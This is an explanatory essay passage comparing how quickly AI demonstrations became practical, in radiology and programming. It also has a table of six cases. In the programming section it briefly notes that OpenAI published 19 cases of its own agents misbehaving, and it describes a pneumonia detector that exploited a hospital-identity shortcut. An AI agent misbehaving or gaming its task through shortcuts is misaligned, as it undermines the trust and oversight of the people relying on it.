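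Hinton has since admitted that the forecast about jobs was wrong, according to Bolt (2026), *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*. In 2025 he told *The New York Times* that he had been speaking only about reading images, and that he had the direction right but the timing wrong. The images are a fair test of that defence, and several things slowed AI even there:

- Most tools look for one or a few conditions, while a radiologist has to notice anything unusual.
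- Networks often do worse in hospitals they weren't trained in. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues tested a pneumonia detector and found that it could tell almost perfectly which hospital an X-ray came from. It could then use how common pneumonia was at each hospital as a shortcut.
- Regulators and insurers want a person to take responsibility for the diagnosis.
- Reading images takes only about a third of a radiologist's time, according to Mousa. When reading gets faster, hospitals may also order more scans.

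Good evidence on patients took longer still. In January 2020 Google reported a system that made fewer errors than radiologists on past mammograms, the X-rays used to screen for breast cancer. A Swedish trial of a different system began enrolling women in April 2021. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two groups. In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is usual in Sweden. In the other, AI first estimated the risk of cancer, then one radiologist read most of the images and two read those at highest risk. These radiologists could also see the places the AI had marked.

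Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and did not cause more false alarms. Earlier results had shown that AI reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but that difference could be due to chance. The researchers had to wait two years after screening to count those cancers, so part of this delay was unavoidable.

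Nearly ten years after Hinton's remark, a person still looked at every image in the best-tested use of AI in radiology. He may yet be right about reading images, but his forecast treated that one task as a radiologist's whole job.

### Programming

DeepMind's AlphaCode, announced in February 2022, wrote programs for programming contests on the site Codeforces. It generated up to a million candidate programs for each problem and discarded about 99% because they failed the example tests in the problem statement. It then grouped the rest by behaviour and submitted ten. Across ten contests with more than 5,000 entrants each, it ranked on average in the top 54%, about level with a typical competitor.

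AlphaCode never became a widely used product. The first popular AI assistant for programmers was GitHub Copilot, which ran on an OpenAI language model trained on code. It opened to everyone in June 2022, four months after AlphaCode's announcement. Copilot could be useful with far less accuracy because it suggested a few lines at a time and programmers could ignore bad suggestions. In an early experiment by GitHub and Microsoft researchers, 95 programmers wrote a small web server, and those with Copilot finished 56% faster.

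The experiment used a short, self-contained task, much like a contest problem. METR's 2025 trial was closer to real work. It recruited 16 experienced developers of large open-source projects, who had worked on their projects for about five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. Most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

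Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with an uncertainty range of 2% to 39% longer. The developers had predicted that AI would cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. METR suggested that AI slowed them down because they already knew their projects very well, the projects had high standards and many unwritten rules, and checking and correcting the AI's code took a lot of time. People new to a project might have gained more.

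The result became outdated. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Ten of the original developers now took 18% less time with AI, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. Both ranges include no effect, but METR thought the true gain was probably larger because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, as the trial randomly required. Some declined to take part, and others withheld the tasks on which AI would have helped most.

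By then developers were giving AI whole tasks instead of accepting its suggestions. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it found. By comparison, people had needed 20 years of work to verify one operating system kernel. Unreliability still limits how much companies can let such agents do unsupervised. By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its own agents misbehaved.

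AlphaCode was a reasonable sign of where programming ability was heading, since its contest rank was genuine and AI systems reached the top of the contest site within three years. It gave little indication of when companies would benefit, because real projects usually lack the exact specifications that come with contest problems.

### Which demonstrations shortened the wait

In the cases in the table, the wait between demonstration and practical use is more closely related to who notices a mistake (last column) than to how difficult the task is.

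| Demonstration | Wait for practical use | Main causes of delay | Who notices a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watson, 2011 | Never became established in cancer care | Method did not generalize; too little data | Often nobody, since the best treatment is unclear |
| Google's driverless ride, 2015 | 5 years to a public service in one area; freeways still closed to it in late 2026 | Rare cases; reliability | Other road users, too late |
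| AI reading of medical images, 2016–17 | About 9 years to a full trial in screening | Evidence and regulation; data that differ between hospitals | A radiologist, if one also looks |
| OpenAI's robot hand, 2018–19 | Over 7 years, by another method | Data; method did not generalize | Whoever picks up the dropped part |
| AlphaFold 2, 2020 | 8 months | Almost none | A scientist, by experiment |
| AlphaCode, 2022 | About 3 years to agents that do whole tasks | Reliability in large projects | A programmer or an automatic test |

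AI systems moved from demonstration to practical use faster when users could easily discard bad results. ChatGPT spread within weeks because a wrong answer usually did its user little harm. In contrast, a small risk of injury kept driverless cars off most roads for years after they could drive well. But checking results takes time, and METR's first trial shows that a tool that needs too much checking can waste more time than it saves.

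Demonstrations also predicted practical use better when the test resembled the final job and included many unseen cases, as AlphaFold 2's contest did. Mahan's ride took place on real streets but was only one trip. *Jeopardy!* tested Watson on many questions, but they had nothing to do with treating cancer. Published failure rates also help. OpenAI disclosed that its robot hand failed four times out of five on the hardest cube scrambles, which was a better guide to how long practical use would take than the video of it succeeding.

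These six cases are famous ones explained after the fact, so they can't establish a rule. The general systems of 2026 may also change the pattern. A specialist product needs new data and engineering for each job, as IBM found, while developers can now start from a model that already handles many jobs. This has shortened the time from demonstration to practical use for software, and robot makers are betting that it will do the same for robots. Researchers must still wait two years to count the cancers that a screening test missed.
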